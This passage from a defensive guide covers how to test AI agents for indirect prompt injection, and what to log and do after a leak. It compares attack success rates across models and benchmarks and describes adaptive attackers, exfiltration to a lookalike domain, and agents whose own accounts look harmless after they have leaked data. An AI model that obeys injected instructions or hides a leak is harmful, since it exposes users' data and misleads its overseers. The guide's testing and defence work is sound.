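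Testers should base the score on the records of the test host, the proxy and the name server, because the agent's own account can look harmless after a successful attack, as it usually did in the Silent Egress experiment. Gray Swan, a company that sells automated attack tools and monitoring for agents, warns that users can't protect themselves from attacks they can't see. Testers should count any unexpected contact with the test host as a failure, even if they can't find the marker in the request, since the agent may have altered the data first. They should count refused requests separately, because these show that the model obeyed the attacker and that the proxy stopped the leak.

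Testers should also open the agent's replies in the same applications that users have, to catch images and link previews that load automatically.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to present an adaptive method that isolates variables. This means changing one thing between runs, such as the model or a filter, and keeping everything else the same. A team that changes both at once can't tell which affected the result.

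### Counting completed tasks as well as leaks

An agent that refuses every request never leaks anything, so a leak rate means little without a measure of useful work. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measures both for agents that help run computer networks. The agent receives a task and a document, such as a support ticket or a log excerpt, and chooses one tool to call. In 80 of the 130 scenarios, the document contains an attack, such as a false claim that a manager has approved a change. In ten others, a change has actually been approved and the agent should make it.

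With no defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. A second model call that reviewed each choice without seeing the document reduced this to 10%. Blocking the tool for changing configurations reduced it to 5%, but also stopped every approved change. The best defence was a gate that checked the official approval record, which blocked every unsafe action and allowed every approved change. The gate works only if attackers can't alter that record. The three models tested were small and old, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the 82.5% figure.

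A company's own test set needs the same mixture of ordinary tasks, tasks with an attack, and legitimate tasks that look risky. For the accounts agent, the last group might include an unusually large payment that matches its purchase order. For every run, the team should record whether anything leaked and whether the agent finished the task.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a team runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has probability p of succeeding, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

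(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would fail about ten times in 1,000 attacks. If no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1% at that confidence level, a team would therefore need about 3,000 trials with no successful attacks.

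Shayoni and colleagues' gate allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attacks, and they report an upper limit of 1.58% on the true rate. Their formula is slightly more cautious than the one above, which gives 1.24%. But the 240 attacks are 80 scenarios, each run with three models, so they are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

Repeating one attack 300 times mostly shows how the agent handles that attack. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. Independent attempts with a 17.8% success rate would almost certainly have produced a success well before the 200th, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. A result therefore needs to include the number of attempts and whether the percentage refers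 to attempts or scenarios.

### Attacks that adapt

AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark behind many of the results for policy systems, helped make this kind of testing common. Developers have had two years to prepare for its standard attacks, so resisting them is a minimum requirement. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) cites that paper and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

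GPT-5.6 scored almost perfectly on known attacks against connectors in OpenAI's tests, according to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the average attack success rate in OpenAI's indirect tests was between 2.94% and 3.77%, depending on the version. It adds that these are success rates for attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

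Google was testing with adaptive attacks before the Nasr paper. Google DeepMind (2025) generated injections automatically and trained Gemini to ignore them. SecurityWeek reports that in one email scenario, an adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that its testers measure each attack across many different conversations, because a real attacker doesn't know what the user has already said.

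Anthropic's card shows how much a score depends on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade by training it longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The last column shows the scores with probes added, which is Anthropic's term for filters that inspect a tool's results before the model acts on them.

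| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended thinking on.*

Opus 5 looked fairly safe in the first test and almost defenceless in the second, although the model and scenarios were the same. Anthropic considers the test deliberately favourable to the attacker, who practises on the exact scenarios used for scoring. Real attackers usually don't know how their target works, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. However, Gray Swan trained the first version only against earlier Claude models, so an attacker who practised on the current ones might have done better.

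Fable 5.1's score also depends on a second model. When a safety classifier detects certain cybersecurity content, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks occurred in responses from Opus 4.8, and none in the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous requests. An operator should test the whole product, including any model it falls back on.

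### Current results by model

The broadest comparison in Anthropic's card uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with model developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the public competition behind it, in which participants tried to hijack agents. The benchmark now has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. The rate for most of the others was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's highest rate was 4.1%, when it operated a graphical interface.

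Anthropic also tested browser agents in 110 environments, with 10 attempts in each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on outgoing tool calls. If the environments are independent, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar environments with auto mode. Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result does not cover attacks designed to defeat auto mode.

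OpenAI's system card of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also covers prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded. That is slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%, but the difference means little unless OpenAI tested both models with the same attacks.

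PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, includes newer models from all three companies. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
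| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

*Ten of the 22 models on the leaderboard.*

The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap heavily, so the test doesn't establish which is safer. Grok 4.7 did better than Grok 4.5, and the gap is much too large to be chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than K3, so a team should repeat its tests whenever the model changes, even if the change is supposed to be an upgrade.

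These testers all have commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they test, Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring, and PromptArmor sells help with the risks of AI products. PromptArmor also promotes FrontierBreach partly by citing how often its attacks succeed against leading models. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they may influence which attacks and settings a company publishes.

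### Why scores from different tests don't compare

Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and began running the test with its blocking classifiers on. Opus 5 scored 10.0% in FrontierBreach.

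Model rankings can also change from one test to another. Every Claude model in Anthropic's comparison did better than every model from another company, but in FrontierBreach two Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra ranked ahead of Fable 5.2. FrontierBreach tested some newer models, which may explain part of the difference.

Companies also measure different things. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks against connectors and gave a robustness score, where higher is better. Anthropic gives attack success rates, where lower is better, for several kinds of agent. Test conditions can differ even within one benchmark. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection probes, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

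A buyer can use a single test to narrow the choice of models, ignoring small differences in the results. After that, the buyer's own test is better evidence because it includes their tools, data and network rules. A model with a 10% attack success rate may be acceptable in an agent that can't send anything out, but even a 1% rate may be unsafe in an agent that can empty a bank account.

### Input detectors and false alarms

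An input detector flags outside text that looks like an injection. Suppose an agent reads a million web pages and ten of them contain an attack, which is close to the rate Khodayari and colleagues found. Suppose the detector catches 99% of the bad pages and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| Pages | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9.9 |
| Good | 999,990 | About 10,000 |

The detector therefore raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and anyone who had to check them all would soon stop expecting to find anything. Catching the last 1% of bad pages would barely change the ratio. The detector would have to flag only about one good page in 100,000 to bring the ratio down to one to one.

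The same detector is much more useful where attacks are common. If one in every 100 messages sent to a public enquiry form contained an injection, the detector would raise 99 real alarms and 99 false ones for every 10,000 messages. Operators lack the number they most need when a developer publishes a detector's accuracy without the share of bad pages in the test.

Alarms are also less of a problem if software can respond to them with little disruption, for instance by withholding the flagged text or letting the agent keep reading but not send anything. Anthropic's probes work without a person, and they made the stronger coding attacks much less successful, but the attacker still got through at least once in each of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5. Anthropic's prompt-injection results don't include how often the probes flag harmless text, so they can't be used to weigh the probes' benefit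 against their false alarms.

### What to log

Software outside the agent's control should record every tool call and connection, so that someone investigating an alert can work out what the agent did.

| What to record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Requested host, final host and each redirect between them | Where the data went |
| The text that preceded the call, and where it came from | What may have steered the agent |
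| The credential used, identified by a name or number | What an attacker may now be able to reach |
| The tool, its arguments and the amount of data sent | What the agent did, and how much could have leaked |
| The rule that allowed or refused the call | What needs correcting |

The record of what the agent read beforehand should cover the whole session, since an instruction may take effect many steps later. Proxy logs do not cover images and previews that load on other machines. Browsers can fill part of that gap by reporting requests that a content security policy blocked.

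A log like this is sensitive. It should never contain the credential's value, the agent should not be able to edit it, and only the people who investigate incidents should be able to read the text. If a team uses another agent to summarise the logs, that agent will read any injected instructions stored there. Shayoni and colleagues include logs and monitoring alerts among the documents that can carry an attack, so a log-reading agent should have the same limits as any other agent that handles outside text.

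### Which signs deserve an alert

The best alarms are for events that have almost no innocent explanation. A team can leave a marker in the real system too, such as a fake key stored beside genuine ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any attempt to do so deserves immediate attention. The following events also justify an alert:

- the agent tries to reach an internal address that its job doesn't require;
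- someone uses the agent's credential from a computer where the agent doesn't run;
- a request reaches an outside service but is missing from the proxy's log;
- a command tries to change the agent's own settings or list of permitted hosts.

Weaker signs are more useful in combination. An installer may contact an unlisted host for ordinary reasons, and most of the detector's alarms in the example above are false. The software could instead alert someone only when the agent reads a flagged page and then tries to contact an unlisted host. If one in 1,000 of the wrongly flagged pages precedes such an attempt, the 10,000 false alarms fall to ten. The combined rule still misses attacks that use a permitted host.

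### Responding to a suspected leak

Suppose an alert shows that the accounts agent has sent payment records to `supplier-billing.example`, a lookalike domain that a staff member had added to the list by mistake. The team should respond in this order.

1. **Stop the session.** A running agent can leak more data while people investigate. The team should also pause scheduled runs and any other agent that shares its memory, and keep the logs and the session's text as evidence.
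2. **Revoke the tokens.** This includes every credential the session could read, even ones it didn't use. Refresh tokens should go first. Some services continue to accept an access token until it expires, so the team may need to ask the supplier to suspend the account.
3. **Block the host.** The block should cover every agent in the company and any host that redirected the request. Revoking tokens comes first because an attacker can use a stolen token from their own computer, where the company's block has no effect.
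4. **Find the affected data.** The team should search the logs for every session that contacted the host, and assume that anything those sessions could read may have leaked. It also has to look for copies of the injected text in the agent's memory and in ordinary records. The people whose data leaked may need to be told, and the law may set a deadline.
5. **Correct the rule.** Removing the lookalike from the list fixes this case. The team also has to find out how the entry got there, for instance because nobody compared it with the supplier's contract.

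Before restarting the agent, the team should repeat the attack on the isolated copy, with markers in place of the payment records, and check that ordinary invoices still go through. The team then adds the attack to its permanent test set. Other companies' incidents are also worth adding. Google uses internal and external programmes to find and catalogue new attacks on its Workspace products, and a smaller team can turn each relevant public disclosure into a test of its own agent.
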